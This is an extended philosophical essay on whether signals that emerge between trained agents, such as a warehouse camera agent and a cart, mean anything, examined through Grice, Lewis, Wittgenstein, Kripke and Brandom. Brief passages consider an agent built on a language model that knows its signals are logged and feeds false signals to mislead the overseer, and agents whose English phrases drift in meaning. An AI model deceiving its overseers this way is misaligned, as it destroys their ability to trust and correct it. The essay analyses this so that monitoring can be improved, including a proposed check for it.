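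The last step is the weakest because, after years of accurate signals, Revere might read the lanterns as he would a gauge, going straight from two lanterns to "by sea" without thinking about the sexton. The encyclopedia raises the same difficulty for ordinary language, since readers usually understand a sentence without apparent reasoning about the writer. Schiffer dropped the requirement that recognition of the speaker's intention be a reason for belief. On a simplified version of his view, the speaker intends the audience to believe something partly because the signal is suitably related to it, and both sides should know that the speaker intends this. A well-established code could supply the relation.

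The argument fails earlier for agents trained by reinforcement. It assumes that each side follows its rule because of what it wants and what it expects the other to do, which isn't true of these agents. Planer and Godfrey-Smith write that a rational agent can respond to behaviour it only imagines in its partner, while reinforcement works only through behaviour that actually occurs and has effects.

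A sender in the urn scheme can be slow to adjust to a new receiver. Suppose its urn for state 1 has gained 100 balls marked A, so it now holds 101 balls marked A and one marked B. We then replace the receiver with one that follows the opposite code and never changes. The sender can now succeed in state 1 only by drawing the single B, a 1 in 102 chance. Failures leave the urn unchanged, so it takes on average 102 occurrences of state 1 to get the first success. By contrast, if the sexton heard that Revere had misremembered the code, he could hang one lantern instead of two that same night. A network with fixed weights will never adjust unless its inputs include information about the receiver and it learned during training to use that information.

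Trained agents do better on Lewis's requirement of a rival regularity. Lepore and Stone argue that honeybees fail it, even though their dances coordinate them very well, because a bee whose behaviour is hardwired couldn't have done otherwise. The camera agent and the cart could have learned the opposite code, but neither uses its code because it expects the other to.

### Does anyone mean anything by m2?

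These considerations yield an argument that the signals of simple trained agents have only natural meaning:

1. A signal has non-natural meaning only if someone means something by it.
2. To mean something by a signal, one must have Grice's three intentions.
3. The camera agent does not have these intentions.
4. Nobody else has them on its behalf.

If all four premises are true, m2 means "spill or person" only as spots mean measles.

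The argument needs its last premise because artefacts can get their meaning from people's intentions. Grice was inclined to say that a red traffic light meant that the traffic was to stop, although it would be odd to say that the city corporation meant this by that particular change to red. The light's meaning still involves some reference to people's intentions. The warehouse designers specified the payoffs and let training find the code, so they did not choose a meaning for m2. They could give it one afterwards, for example by wiring it to a lamp labelled "hazard" to warn the staff. They would then have set up a signal to inform the staff, but not to inform the cart.

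The camera agent's input is an image of the aisle. It cannot see the cart or tell whether the cart has responded, and its training gave it no incentive to represent the cart's reasons. The cart is also poorly suited to be an audience in Grice's sense, because it stops on receiving m2 much as the man in Grice's example blushes.

One reply is that Grice asks for too much. Planer and Godfrey-Smith mention Richard Moore's argument that Gricean communication requires less insight into other minds than most philosophers have thought. If Moore is right, great apes can plausibly do it. Jonathan Bennett suggested in *The Meaning-Nominalist Strategy* that a speaker need only rely on the audience recognising the intention, rather than intend them to recognise it. Dorit Bar-On looks for a middle ground in expressive behaviour such as a dog's growl, which shows others the animal's state of mind and what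 it is about to do, without any intention about their beliefs.

These proposals can include apes, dogs and young children. They don't help the camera agent much, because each still requires the sender to have a mind, with either a goal concerning the audience or a state to express. Bennett's version also requires the audience to recognise the speaker's aim and trust the speaker.

Another reply is to define intention by behaviour. The fork-tailed drongo, an African bird, steals food by imitating the alarm calls of other species. Planer and Godfrey-Smith report that it is more likely to switch to a different call after an attempt fails, and that it steals more successfully as a result. If an animal keeps trying different means until it reaches its goal, that is good behavioural evidence that it intends a response. The camera agent never does this, since it sends one signal per round and doesn't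 learn what the cart did.

If the camera could also see the cart and send several signals in a round, we could train it to repeat m2 whenever the cart kept moving. By a purely behavioural standard, the camera would then intend the cart to stop, but a short table pairing each combination of aisle and cart states with a signal would produce the same behaviour. Persistence would be better evidence of intention if the camera also found ways around obstacles it had not met in training. Even that would support only the first of Grice's intentions, because an agent can try to make a cart stop without intending the cart to recognise the attempt.

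Grice's criteria for judging what speakers intend help us choose between the possible intentions of someone who has intentions, but they don't show that an agent has any. He thought that we judge speakers' intentions as we judge anyone's, by assuming that they intend the normal effects of what they do and by considering what would suit their purposes. A man who calls for a "pump" at a fire, for example, doesn't want a bicycle pump. These remarks may seem to favour a behavioural standard, as may Grice's reluctance to fill our conversations with "armies of complicated psychological occurrences". But although the normal effect of m2 is that the cart stops, this doesn't show that the camera agent intends to stop it, just as we don't infer that rain intends to make streets wet because it normally does.

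The most far-reaching reply is that non-natural meaning doesn't require anyone to mean anything. Philosophers have usually explained the meaning of signals through their users' beliefs and intentions. Birch points out that mental representation is no less mysterious than signaling. If we can explain signals without assuming minds, as Skyrms's models suggest, we might explain mental representation as signaling that has moved inside the organism. Birch also thinks that non-natural meaning must arise somehow from natural meaning. Grice left room for this, saying that his distinction did not rule out explaining one kind of meaning in terms of the other.

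Planer and Godfrey-Smith add that there is no sharp boundary between following a code and communicating by intention. Baboons seem to fall between the two. A low-ranking female takes a threatening grunt as aimed at her if she and the caller have recently fought, but not if they have recently groomed each other. She appears to use some understanding of the caller to interpret the grunt, whether or not the caller uses any such understanding to produce it. At the intentional end of the range, a hunter can cut an X on a tree to tell a companion that he has already searched that path, and the companion can work out what he meant even though they have never used the sign before.

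This reply succeeds against the conclusion that m2 has *only* natural meaning. Despite the problems with its baseline, functional content can be false without anyone intending anything, so Grice's two kinds of meaning are not the only possibilities. But neither Birch nor Skyrms attributes intentions to the camera agent, and it is still true that nobody means anything by m2.

### Agents built on language models

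Agents built on language models are a less clear-cut case, because they learned from an enormous amount of human communication and can process a description of their receiver before sending a signal.

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, present the debate as three claims that cannot all be true: what chatbots write is meaningful, writing is meaningful only if there are communicative intentions behind it, and chatbots have no such intentions. Emily Bender and colleagues reject the first claim in their 2021 paper on "stochastic parrots", which describes the meaning readers find in such text as an illusion. Others, including Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye (2025), have since defended scepticism in more detail. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) hold that the text is meaningful and that philosophers should rethink the theories of language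 they built around human speakers. On this approach, what it takes to intend or express something is open to revision.

Stone and Stojnić give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have communicative intentions. Training rewards chatbots for producing text that raters prefer, which is not guaranteed to consistently favour text expressing any particular proposition. A chatbot might have learned only that answers containing "yes" do well. Many philosophers also think that forming an intention means committing to a course of action and no longer considering options that conflict with it. A system that picks the highest-scoring output may never make such a commitment. The scores reflect what raters liked on average, rather than what the current user believes. It is even harder to see how they could reflect Grice's requirement that the audience respond because it recognises the speaker's intention.

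These reasons are weaker than they seem, because most of them concern what training rewarded. Natural selection favored our ancestors for leaving descendants, not for expressing propositions, yet people have communicative intentions. What a process selects for doesn't determine which mechanisms it produces. The point about commitment does concern the trained system, but it is weaker for agents that write out a plan and then use it to guide their later steps. Stone and Stojnić reply that intermediate reasoning may make the output more coherent but that the same reward model still guides the choice, which is again an argument about training.

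A modified version of the warehouse example would provide more direct evidence. Suppose the camera agent is a language model, and we tell it that a technician has just reversed the cart's rule. If it swaps its signals before the first failure, it is responding to behaviour it expects but has not observed. Lewis's argument required this ability, and the urn sender lacked it. To test whether the agent relies on the receiver recognising its intention, we could tell it that a person now drives the cart and believes the signals come from a faulty lamp flickering at random. A sender with Grice's third intention should expect m2 to fail, and should first try to show the driver that someone is sending the signals.

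Passing both tests would not prove that the model had Gricean intentions. Stone and Stojnić note that researchers disagree about whether chatbots track beliefs at all or only exploit superficial cues in the text, so the tests would need many unfamiliar variations. But a model that kept passing them would be very different from the original camera agent, and its training on raters' preferences would not explain the difference away.

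Stone and Stojnić reject the claim that meaningful writing requires communicative intentions. In one of their examples, a doctor tries to text "Don't forget the test at 4pm" to a child but accidentally sends it to the nurse. A nurse who carries out a test at four can fairly claim to have followed the doctor's instructions. The doctor didn't intend to tell the nurse anything, but the message was in English, so it still had a meaning the nurse could recover. They argue that "Madrid is the capital of Spain" can likewise be a true English sentence when a chatbot produces it, whether or not the chatbot means anything by it.

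This works only where there is already a public language. It helps an overseer whose agents write to each other in ordinary English, but m2 belongs to no language outside the warehouse. Agents that start with English can also move away from it during joint training. If a camera agent came to send "all fine" whenever there was a person in the aisle, and the cart learned to stop in response, the English meaning of "all fine" would not change, and an overseer who relied on it would be wrong about the aisle whenever it was sent.

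### The overseer as eavesdropper

The cart is the audience for m2, and the overseer is an eavesdropper. On Grice's account, a speaker relies on the audience to recognize an intention, and a third party's recognition plays no part. Strawson proposed that an audience understands a speaker correctly only if it attributes to the speaker the complex intention the speaker really has. An eavesdropper can also attribute that intention. A British officer who saw two lanterns in the belfry would understand them if he worked out what the sexton wanted Revere to think.

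If an agent has communicative intentions, the overseer can look for them as Grice describes, by considering how the agent normally uses the signal, what would serve its purpose in this situation, and sometimes what it says when asked. An answer is weak evidence, though. Grice noticed that a philosopher asked to explain an obscure passage in their own work may be deciding how readers should take it rather than remembering what it meant.

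If the camera agent has no intention behind m2, the overseer has to read m2 as a doctor reads a symptom. In one of Grice's sentences, spots that mean nothing to the speaker mean measles to the doctor. The doctor knows what causes the spots as well as how often they occur with measles, which helps with a patient who doesn't resemble earlier ones. Likewise, an overseer who finds out which features of the image lead to m2 has some basis for predicting what the camera agent will send for a fallen pallet. If the prediction is wrong, the overseer has made a mistake, but the camera agent hasn't lied.

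People can easily see intentions where there are none. Planer and Godfrey-Smith think people are "enthusiastic sign-detectors", whose experience with words and maps leads them to describe much simpler systems in the same terms. An overseer who thinks the camera agent is warning the cart about people might expect it to repeat the warning if the cart doesn't stop, or to stay silent while the cart is away for repairs. The camera agent will do neither. It will keep sending m2 whenever there is a spill or a person in the aisle, even when the cart is away.

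The opposite mistake is to treat a signal as a symptom when the sender knows who is reading it. Measles spots don't change when a doctor looks at them, but the handkerchief was left at the murder scene because a detective would treat it as a natural sign. The camera agent could not plan anything like this because its input contains nothing about the overseer, but an agent built on a language model may have read that someone logs its signals. Deception does not require intention, but an agent that intended to mislead the overseer could produce false symptoms wherever the overseer had come to rely on them, including situations where the earlier log was completely accurate. One check is to compare the signals the agent sends in the same states with and without information about the log. A difference would show that its signals depend on whether it has been told about a reader other than the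 cart.

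## Meaning as use, and coordination without shared interpretation

A signal might get its meaning from its role in the agents' shared activity, whatever anyone intends by it. Ludwig Wittgenstein developed this idea in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), where he says that, for a large class of words, a word's meaning is its use in the language. If that is right, m2 can have a meaning in the warehouse even though nobody means anything by it.

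### Taking part in a language game

Wittgenstein imagines a builder and an assistant whose whole language consists of the words "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". The builder calls out a word, and the assistant brings the kind of stone he has learned to bring at that call. Harris, in *Wittgenstein on ‘Primitive’ Languages*, dates the example back at least to the 1930s. It is close to a signaling game, since the builder knows which stone he needs and the assistant acts on the call.

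Wittgenstein thought it mattered little whether we say "slab" names a kind of stone or means "bring me a slab", because we describe the word's role completely when we say when the builder calls it and what the assistant then does. A use theorist can treat the dispute over whether m2 is a report or an order in the same way, holding that no fact beyond what the two agents do decides between the English glosses.

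Wittgenstein called such activities language-games. He objected to treating representation as the general form of meaning, but *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) points out that he did not deny that words can represent things.

On this view, to understand a signal is to be able to use it correctly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "to understand a language means to be master of a technique." The assistant understands "slab" if he can do his part of the work. By the same standard, an overseer understands m2 if they could take over from the camera agent or the cart and play correctly.

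People use any word in countless ways, and most of these can't affect its meaning. Otherwise, every odd remark about slabs would change what "slab" means. In *Meaning* (1998), Paul Horwich therefore ties a word's meaning to one basic regularity in how people use it. Together with other factors, such as speakers' beliefs, this regularity explains the rest of the word's use. For "and", the regularity is the tendency to accept "p and q" exactly when one accepts both p and q.

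For m2, the basic regularity depends on how the network works. Suppose the camera agent detects spills by their shine. Glare on a dry floor then fits the regularity that explains its use of m2, so sending m2 in glare is not a mistake. If the agent instead recognises the outline of a puddle and glare disrupts this recognition, sending m2 in glare departs from the regularity. The log could be the same in both cases, so an overseer who accepted Horwich's account would have to study the mechanism as well as the log.

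In the 1990s Luc Steels began running language games with artificial agents. In a simple version, the naming game, a speaker picks an object and says a name for it, inventing one if necessary. If the hearer already has that name for the object, both agents drop their other names for it. If not, the hearer adds the name to its list. *Lexical Consensus* (2026) reports that in such models a whole population can converge on a shared vocabulary without central control. Zubek and colleagues observe that each agent changes the game for the others. For example, if one agent starts to call a cuboid stone "glud", the others have to pick up the word to work with that agent.

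*Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) argues that a protocol learned by reinforcement meets Wittgenstein's criteria for a language game. The agents use their signals regularly and as part of a coordinated activity, and there are public criteria for correct use. The last claim is the hardest to defend, because it is unclear what makes a use correct in a situation that has never come up.

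### A signal in place of "plus"

Saul Kripke raised this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 + 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that you have always used "plus" for a different function, quus, which gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All your past answers fit both functions. The sceptic lets you cite any fact about your past behaviour or your mind, and asks which one makes it true that you meant addition.

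We can ask the same about m2. In training, the camera agent saw clear aisles, spills and people. These two rules fit every round:

- Send m1 if the aisle is clear, and m2 otherwise.
- Send m2 if there is a spill or a person, and m1 otherwise.

For a fallen pallet, the first rule requires m2 and the second requires m1. Adding that the designers wanted m2 to indicate hazards does not help, because their past use of "hazard" also fits many rules. Kripke's sceptic raises the same objection to someone who explains adding in terms of counting.

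An overseer can show the camera agent a picture of a pallet to find out which signal it will send, but this doesn't answer the sceptic's question of what would make that signal right or wrong.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, apply the argument to trained networks. They trained small language models to add numbers up to a certain length and then tested them on longer ones. These are the percentages of sums that the models got exactly right:

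| Model | Longest numbers in training | Within that length | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-135M | 6 digits | 94.67 | 15.85 | 0 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | 98.60 | 13.60 | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | 76.12 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B with column positions | 20 digits | 91.80 | 72.85 | 34.20 |

The last model received extra information about which digits stand in the same column, but not about how to carry. The examples left open how to continue, and the format of the numbers strongly affected how the network continued. These models are small, so the figures are weak evidence about what the best current systems can do. They also don't settle the sceptic's question of whether a failing model follows some other rule or follows the rule for addition badly.

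Lewis thought the obvious answer to Kripke was right, that adding is going on in the same way, while "quadding" means doing something different once the numbers get big. Addition is the more natural function, so it is a better candidate for what someone means. This favours the first rule for m2, since "not clear" is simpler than "spill or person". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) cites Paul Boghossian's doubt that any one notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. An overseer also faces a practical risk, because the continuation people find most natural may not be the one a network has learned.

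### Two frozen networks

Dispositionalists answer Kripke by appealing to what a speaker would do as well as what the speaker has done. In *The Rule-Following Considerations*, Boghossian treats it as a familiar lesson that actual use alone cannot fix meaning. He sees Kripke's claim that dispositions cannot fix it either as the controversial step.

Kripke's first objection is that human dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to grasp, so no one has a disposition to add them, and our dispositions fit both addition and a function that differs from it only for those numbers. This objection largely doesn't apply to a network with fixed weights. If the network takes grey-scale images of 64 by 64 pixels with 256 shades, there are 256⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible images, which is a finite number, and the weights determine a signal for every one.

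The second objection is the problem of error again. Someone who always forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19. If their dispositions determine what they mean, they mean some function other than addition, and 28 is correct. The same reasoning would make m2 correct in glare.

Jared Warren proposes to count only dispositions in normal conditions, when nothing such as exhaustion interferes with the person's thinking. For the camera agent, we could exclude a cracked lens or a corrupted memory chip. But glare can affect a camera that works properly. If we call glare abnormal because it leads to the wrong signal, we have already assumed what m2 means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection to Warren's proposal for people.

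Kripke's last objection is that dispositions concern what someone will do, while meaning concerns what they should do. A dispositional account would let the overseer predict the frozen network's signals but not criticise them.

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. We are entitled to say that a grocer means five by "five" if his use agrees with ours in enough cases, and saying so is useful when we buy apples. Someone isolated since birth has no one else's use to compare with their own, so whatever seems right to them counts as right.

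The camera agent and the cart are hardly a community. Only the camera agent sends signals, so there is no second sender to compare it with, and neither agent can learn from a failure once training has ended. A second camera agent with the same weights would agree with the first about every image, but relying on that agreement would be like checking a newspaper against another copy of it, to use Wittgenstein's comparison. A camera agent trained separately would be a more independent check, but if the two disagreed about pallets, nothing in the warehouse would determine which was right.

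Barman and colleagues draw a related contrast between a speaker, whom an ongoing practice holds to a rule, and a model under test, which is checked only against a benchmark, a fixed record of judgments about fixed cases. Rewards correct the agents during training, but that training included no pallets. After training, only people can supply the practice. If the operators would retrain a camera agent that sent m1 for a pallet, then m2 is the correct signal for pallets. The overseer is one of the people whose corrections count, and so would help settle what m2 means. Robert Brandom develops this idea by tying correctness to how participants hold one another to account.

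Simon Blackburn doubts that a community is the answer, because its dispositions are finite too and because whatever seems right to the community as a whole would then be right. Gordon Baker and Peter Hacker think one person can have a practice without a community, by acting regularly on many occasions. On their reading, the camera agent's isolation would not matter, but its regular behaviour during training would still fit both rules for m2.

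### Perfect coordination from separate rooms

All these replies start from agents who succeed together. *Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such agents must also interpret their signals the same way.

In their game, a sender and a receiver are in separate environments, like two rooms. The sender sees a light that is red or green and sends a signal. The receiver, who cannot see the light, opens or closes a switch. Each colour has one right act, and both agents get 1 point if the receiver does it and lose 1 point if not. The sender never sees the act, and nobody tells the agents whether the right act for red is to open or to close the switch, so the signal and the reward are all they both observe.

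Each agent sometimes sends and sometimes receives, and it learns separately in each role. As a sender, it keeps a total of the points it has earned with each signal for each colour. As a receiver, it keeps a total for each act in response to each signal. It favours choices with higher totals and experiments at random less and less over the first 5,000 episodes. It can invent a new signal if it has none that suits the colour it sees, and it forgets signals it has not used in its last 20 episodes.

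Kondylidis and colleagues say that the sender's intent is met if the receiver does what the sender would have done on receiving that signal. This test compares the two agents' rules for acting on a signal, and it doesn't require an intention in Grice's sense. They call an episode a successful misunderstanding if the pair earns a point even though the sender's intent is not met.

Each experiment had two phases of 10,000 episodes, and the researchers ran it 1,000 times. In the first phase the agents learned to coordinate. In the second, they had to work with new partners. The figures are averages at the end of each phase:

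| First phase | Reward | Intent met | Change in second phase | Reward | Intent met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 49% | A third agent joins | 0.80 | 70% |
| Three agents, all pairs play | 0.99 | 98% | A fourth agent joins | 0.99 | 99% |
| Three agents, one pair never plays | 0.99 | 50% | All pairs play | 0.71 | 69% |

In 40% of runs with two agents, the intent was met almost every time, and in another 40% almost never, so the 49% does not mean that each pair half understood each other. The reward was perfect either way. Because a failure loses a point, the later average of 0.80 means that 90% of episodes succeeded. To someone who saw only the average, this could look like a minor loss of accuracy.

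### One misunderstanding, step by step

Suppose that opening is right for red and closing is right for green. Two agents, P and Q, have learned to use the signals x and y as follows:

| Sender | Light | Signal | What the receiver does | Reward | What the sender would do on that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | Red | x | Q opens | 1 | Close |
| P | Green | y | Q closes | 1 | Open |
| Q | Red | y | P opens | 1 | Close |
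| Q | Green | x | P closes | 1 | Open |

Every episode succeeds, and in every episode the receiver does the opposite of what the sender would have done.

Suppose P assumes that Q interprets signals as P does. P sends x for red and earns a point. P would close the switch on receiving x, so it concludes that Q closed it and that closing is right for red. This is false, but nothing P observes will contradict it, because P would see exactly the same lights, signals and rewards if closing really were right for red and Q shared P's interpretation. Q, reasoning in the same way, would reach the same false conclusion.

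A newcomer, T, receives x from P when the light is red and from Q when it is green. T keeps one set of totals for x, whoever sent it, so a response that always works with P always fails with Q. T can do no better than chance as a receiver unless P or Q changes, but as a sender it can invent two new signals for P and Q to learn. The three agents would then average 2/3 of a point. If about half of all runs went this way and the rest recovered fully, the overall average would be 0.83, close to the 0.80 that Kondylidis and colleagues observed. Their agents also ended up with 2.75 signals on average instead of two.

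P has little reason to change. If T closes on x, as Q's signals require, P loses a point each time it sends x to T for red but gains one each time it sends x to Q. By this stage P has also built up large totals and stopped experimenting. The experiment shows only that a misunderstanding can become entrenched under this learning rule. Agents that kept experimenting, or gave less weight to old successes, might recover.

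The results with three agents depend less on the details of learning. Suppose P, Q and T all play with each other, use the same two signals and never fail. P's signals work with both Q and T, so Q and T must respond to them alike. Q's signals work with both P and T, so P and T must also respond alike. All three then have the same receiver's rule, and each must send signals that fit it. If P and T never play each other, the three need not share a rule, because P and T can use one code to send to Q while Q uses the reverse code to send to them.

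Kondylidis and colleagues conclude that a shared interpretation requires at least three agents and that every agent must be able to interact with every other. The second condition seems stronger than necessary. Five agents in a ring, each playing only with its two neighbours, would also need a single code to succeed every time, because each agent's neighbours must respond alike, and in a ring with an odd number of agents this links everyone. A shared interpretation may fail to develop if the population divides into two groups whose members play only with the other group. The researchers tested this with four agents in two pairs, and the reward fell to 0.68 once everyone could play together.

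Neural networks had shown a similar pattern earlier. In *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games* (Graesser, Cho and Kiela, 2019), agents each saw half of an image and had to choose the right caption out of ten after exchanging signals. Two agents did well together, but when an agent played with itself, its success fell to 10%, which is chance. When three or more agents all played with each other, each did as well with itself as with the others. In *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (Bouchacourt and Baroni, 2019), two agents had to choose the better of two tools for a piece of fruit. They swapped roles at random and influenced each other in most games, yet still developed different codes. Kondylidis and colleagues add the test with newcomers and show how agents could draw false conclusions about the game.

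### Misunderstanding, or two one-way codes?

A use theorist has good reason to deny that P and Q misunderstand each other. P's x has a regular use, since P sends it for red and Q responds by opening the switch. Q's x has a different regular use, and P responds to it correctly. Each direction is a perfect signaling system. Two people do something similar when each speaks their own language and understands the other's. Even within one language, people understand "I" although it refers to different people depending on who says it.

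Calling the case a misunderstanding assumes that what an agent does on receiving x shows what it means when it sends x. This is usually reasonable for people, since we expect someone who shouts "stop" to know what to do when they hear it. But P's rules for sending and receiving come from separate records, and its training did not reward it for making them match. So it would be misleading to say that Q thwarted P's intent by opening the switch.

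The conclusion changes if someone relies on x having the same use no matter who sends it. In the imagined case where P works out the right act from its own interpretation, P does misunderstand Q and therefore has a false belief about the game. The actual agents never reason this way, but a person working with an artificial agent might well do so, and the separate rooms are meant to represent that kind of partnership.

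T could learn two practices here if it kept track of the sender. This is a reply to a communal theorist who might object that there is no practice for a newcomer to join, since nobody can teach T *the* correct response to x. An overseer would also need to keep track of the sender. If P and Q send equally often, x would seem to carry no information in a combined log, just as m2 did in the log that spanned a change of code. With a separate decoding table for each sender, the overseer would find that x identifies the colour every time.

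### Judging an overseer by participation

If understanding is the ability to take part, the obvious test of an overseer is to put them in the game. The result depends heavily on their role. An overseer in the cart's place could learn from the payoffs alone to go on m1 and stop on m2, and would earn the full 3.25 without knowing that m2 has to do with spills or people.

The camera agent's role is more demanding. An overseer who took that role thinking m2 meant "person" would send m1 for spills and earn only 3. But an overseer who sent m2 for everything except a clear aisle would get a perfect score, even if the camera agent itself would send m1 for a pallet.

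Success can also come from a different procedure than the one we have in mind. In another test, Barman and colleagues gave a language model, Qwen3-32B, a step-by-step rule for addition and asked it to write out every step. It got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but only 24 of those answers came with correct steps.

Replacing P with Q would make the test even weaker, because an overseer could earn every point while being wrong about which act is right for red. A better test would have the overseer play both roles, with several partners, and would include states the agents did not meet in training. An overseer who kept track of who sent each signal could succeed with both P and Q, which T could not do.

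That overseer could even work out the right act without seeing both rooms. Suppose they find that opening the switch earns a point when P sends x. They also know that P and Q always succeed together, so Q must open the switch when it receives x. If the overseer then sends x to Q for red and earns a point, opening must be the right act for red. They could not have worked this out with only P or only Q as a partner.

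## Inferential role and signals that support no inferences

An overseer who plays with both P and Q can infer the right act for red by using what happens in one exchange as a premise about another. The agents never do this. On inferential-role theories, this is a serious lack, because an expression's meaning depends on what entitles someone to use it, what follows from it and what it excludes.

### Moves into, within and out of language

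In the 1950s the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished three kinds of move that speakers learn to make. They move from the world into language, as when someone sees a red ball and says "This is red". They move within language, as when someone goes from "This is red" to "This is coloured". They also move from language to action, as when someone decides "I'll stop now" and stops. Sellars held that rules govern all these moves and that an expression gets its meaning from its role in them.

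In the warehouse, the camera agent sends m2 when it detects a spill, and the cart stops when it receives m2, but neither ever infers one signal from another.

Gauker (2025) objects that Sellars does not clearly explain what the moves are. This matters here because a thermostat also goes from the state of a room to a signal, and a furnace goes from the signal to an act. Robert Brandom, who developed Sellars's ideas furthest, explains the moves in terms of norms. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats an assertion as a commitment. Someone who says "The aisle is clear" is also committed to what follows from it, such as that nobody is in the aisle, and others may ask for reasons. The speaker is entitled to the claim if they can answer such challenges, or by default if nobody has grounds to challenge it.

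Two claims are incompatible if commitment to one rules out entitlement to the other. Someone who says that an aisle is clear and that a person is standing in it is committed to both claims but can't be entitled to both. Speakers keep score of one another's commitments and entitlements, and understanding a claim means knowing how it changes the score.

In *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, Brandom traces this idea of content to the early work of the logician Gottlob Frege. "The Greeks defeated the Persians at Plataea" has the same conceptual content as its passive version because, whatever else we assume, the same conclusions follow from both. The inferences that matter to content need not be logical. Anyone who knows what "west" and "east" mean can infer from "Pittsburgh is west of Princeton" that Princeton is east of Pittsburgh. Sellars called such inferences material and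 denied that they are logical arguments with an unstated premise.

### The parrot and the camera agent

Brandom imagines a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as any person, but even a piece of iron responds reliably to its surroundings, sorting them into two classes by rusting in some and not in others. The parrot does not treat "That's red" as incompatible with "That's green", as following from "That's scarlet" or as a reason to say "That's coloured". Brandom concludes that the words mean nothing to the parrot, though they can mean something to us.

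It follows that nobody can have just one concept, since grasping a concept means knowing some of its connections with others. Similarly, a language could not consist entirely of reports, because some expressions must also serve as premises and conclusions.

On this view, a signal has conceptual content only if its users can move between it and other signals. The warehouse game allows only moves from the aisle to a signal and from a signal to an act. So m2 has no conceptual content, and the camera agent is in the same position as the parrot.

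A camera agent with a thousand signals for a thousand states would still understand no more than a parrot with a large repertoire. The camera agent never sends m1 and m2 together because each round allows only one signal, but neither agent treats the two signals as incompatible.

### Does content require inference?

The argument concerns only conceptual content, so m2 can still have informational or functional content. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton, 2026) uses the philosopher Huw Price's distinction between representing by tracking something, as a fuel gauge tracks the level of fuel, and representing through a place in a network of inferences, as a sentence does. Someone who thinks of m2 as a gauge reading can accept Brandom's conclusion without giving up that view.

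They do lose a reason to expect one correct English gloss. "Spill or person" and "not clear" support different inferences. If we learn that there is no spill, the first lets us conclude that there is a person, while the second allows that there might be a fallen pallet instead. Nothing in the warehouse ever combines m2 with other information in this way. If content is inferential role, there is no fact about which phrase is right, because they differ only in inferences that m2 does not support.

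One might object that the cart's response is itself a kind of inference. Brandom takes from Michael Dummett the idea that an expression's content has two parts, the circumstances in which its use is appropriate and the consequences of using it. Anyone who uses the expression implicitly endorses the step from the circumstances to the consequences. m2 has both parts, since the camera agent sends it for a spill or a person and the cart then stops. Perhaps the two agents endorse the inference "There is a spill or a person, so stop".

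But we could describe a thermostat and its furnace as endorsing "It is cold, so heat" in the same way. For Brandom, an expression must at least be able to serve as a premise. The cart can't use m2 as a premise for anything, or decline to stop because it has reason to doubt m2. Still, the difference between the cart and a reasoner is partly one of degree, since a cart with more ways to respond to m2 would come closer to using it as a premise.

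### Causal roles inside the agents

The claim that the game contains no other moves is easier to dispute, because it covers only the signals the agents send each other. A network does a lot of processing between receiving an image and sending m2. Whether any of that processing counts as inference depends on which version of the theory we accept.

The causal version identifies content with a pattern of transitions in a system. Block (1998), in *Semantics, conceptual role*, includes both a thought's actual effects and those it would have had in other conditions, but excludes causes and effects unrelated to meaning. For example, if happy thoughts improve people's immunity, that effect is not part of the thoughts' content. The normative version identifies content with the transitions a user *ought* to make.

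Piantadosi and Hill (2022) apply the causal version to language models. They argue that meaning comes from how a model's internal states relate to one another, so we have to examine those states to determine it and can't infer it from the model's architecture, training data or objective.

Suppose two carts both go on m1 and stop on m2. The first uses a table with two rows, and the second keeps a map. When the second cart receives m2, it marks the aisle as blocked, searches for another route, finds none and stops. The two carts' logs are identical. If someone opened a second aisle and added it to the map, the first cart would still stop on m2, but the second would take the new route. In the second cart, m2 leads to a state that combines with other information to produce a conclusion. On the causal version, m2 therefore has an inferential role for the second cart and almost none for the first.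 To tell the carts apart, the overseer has to change the map or look inside them.

Strictly, the inferential role belongs not to the signal but to the state "blocked", which a bump sensor could also trigger. This seems a minor problem, since spoken words also affect reasoning through the states they produce in hearers.

Defenders of the normative version raise a more serious objection. Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on “LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons”*, repeats Brandom's criticism of "regularism", the attempt to reduce following a rule to behaving regularly. If a programming error made the second cart always mark the neighbouring aisle as blocked, that transition would be as regular as any other. Defenders of a purely causal theory would have to count it as part of what m2 means to the cart or find a way to exclude it. Defenders of the normative version could call it a mistake because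 it violates a norm, but they would then have to explain where the norm comes from in a warehouse that contains only two machines.

### Asking back and taking back

Letting the agents exchange several signals is another way to supply the missing moves. Suppose the camera agent first takes a quick look, and glare makes one clear aisle in five seem to contain a hazard. The cart can act at once, or it can send a signal q, which makes the camera agent look again without error. The camera agent then either repeats m2 or sends a new signal, c. Sending q delays the delivery and lowers both agents' payoffs by 0.2. The other payoffs are as before.

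The camera agent now sends m2 first in 60% of rounds, and one in six of these aisles is clear. Without q, the cart would do best to stop on m2, and the pair would average 2.85. With q, the following protocol is an equilibrium. The cart goes at once on m1 and asks after m2. If the camera agent repeats m2, the cart stops; if the camera agent sends c, the cart goes. The cart now does the right act in every state, so the pair earns the original 3.25 less the cost of asking:

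3.25 − 0.6 · 0.2 = 3.13.

Someone who used Brandom's terms could keep score as follows:

| Exchange so far | Camera agent's commitment to a hazard | Entitlement | Cart's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| m2 | Undertaken | Assumed by default | Asks |
| m2, q | In force | In question until the second look | Waits |
| m2, q, m2 | In force | Restored | Stops |
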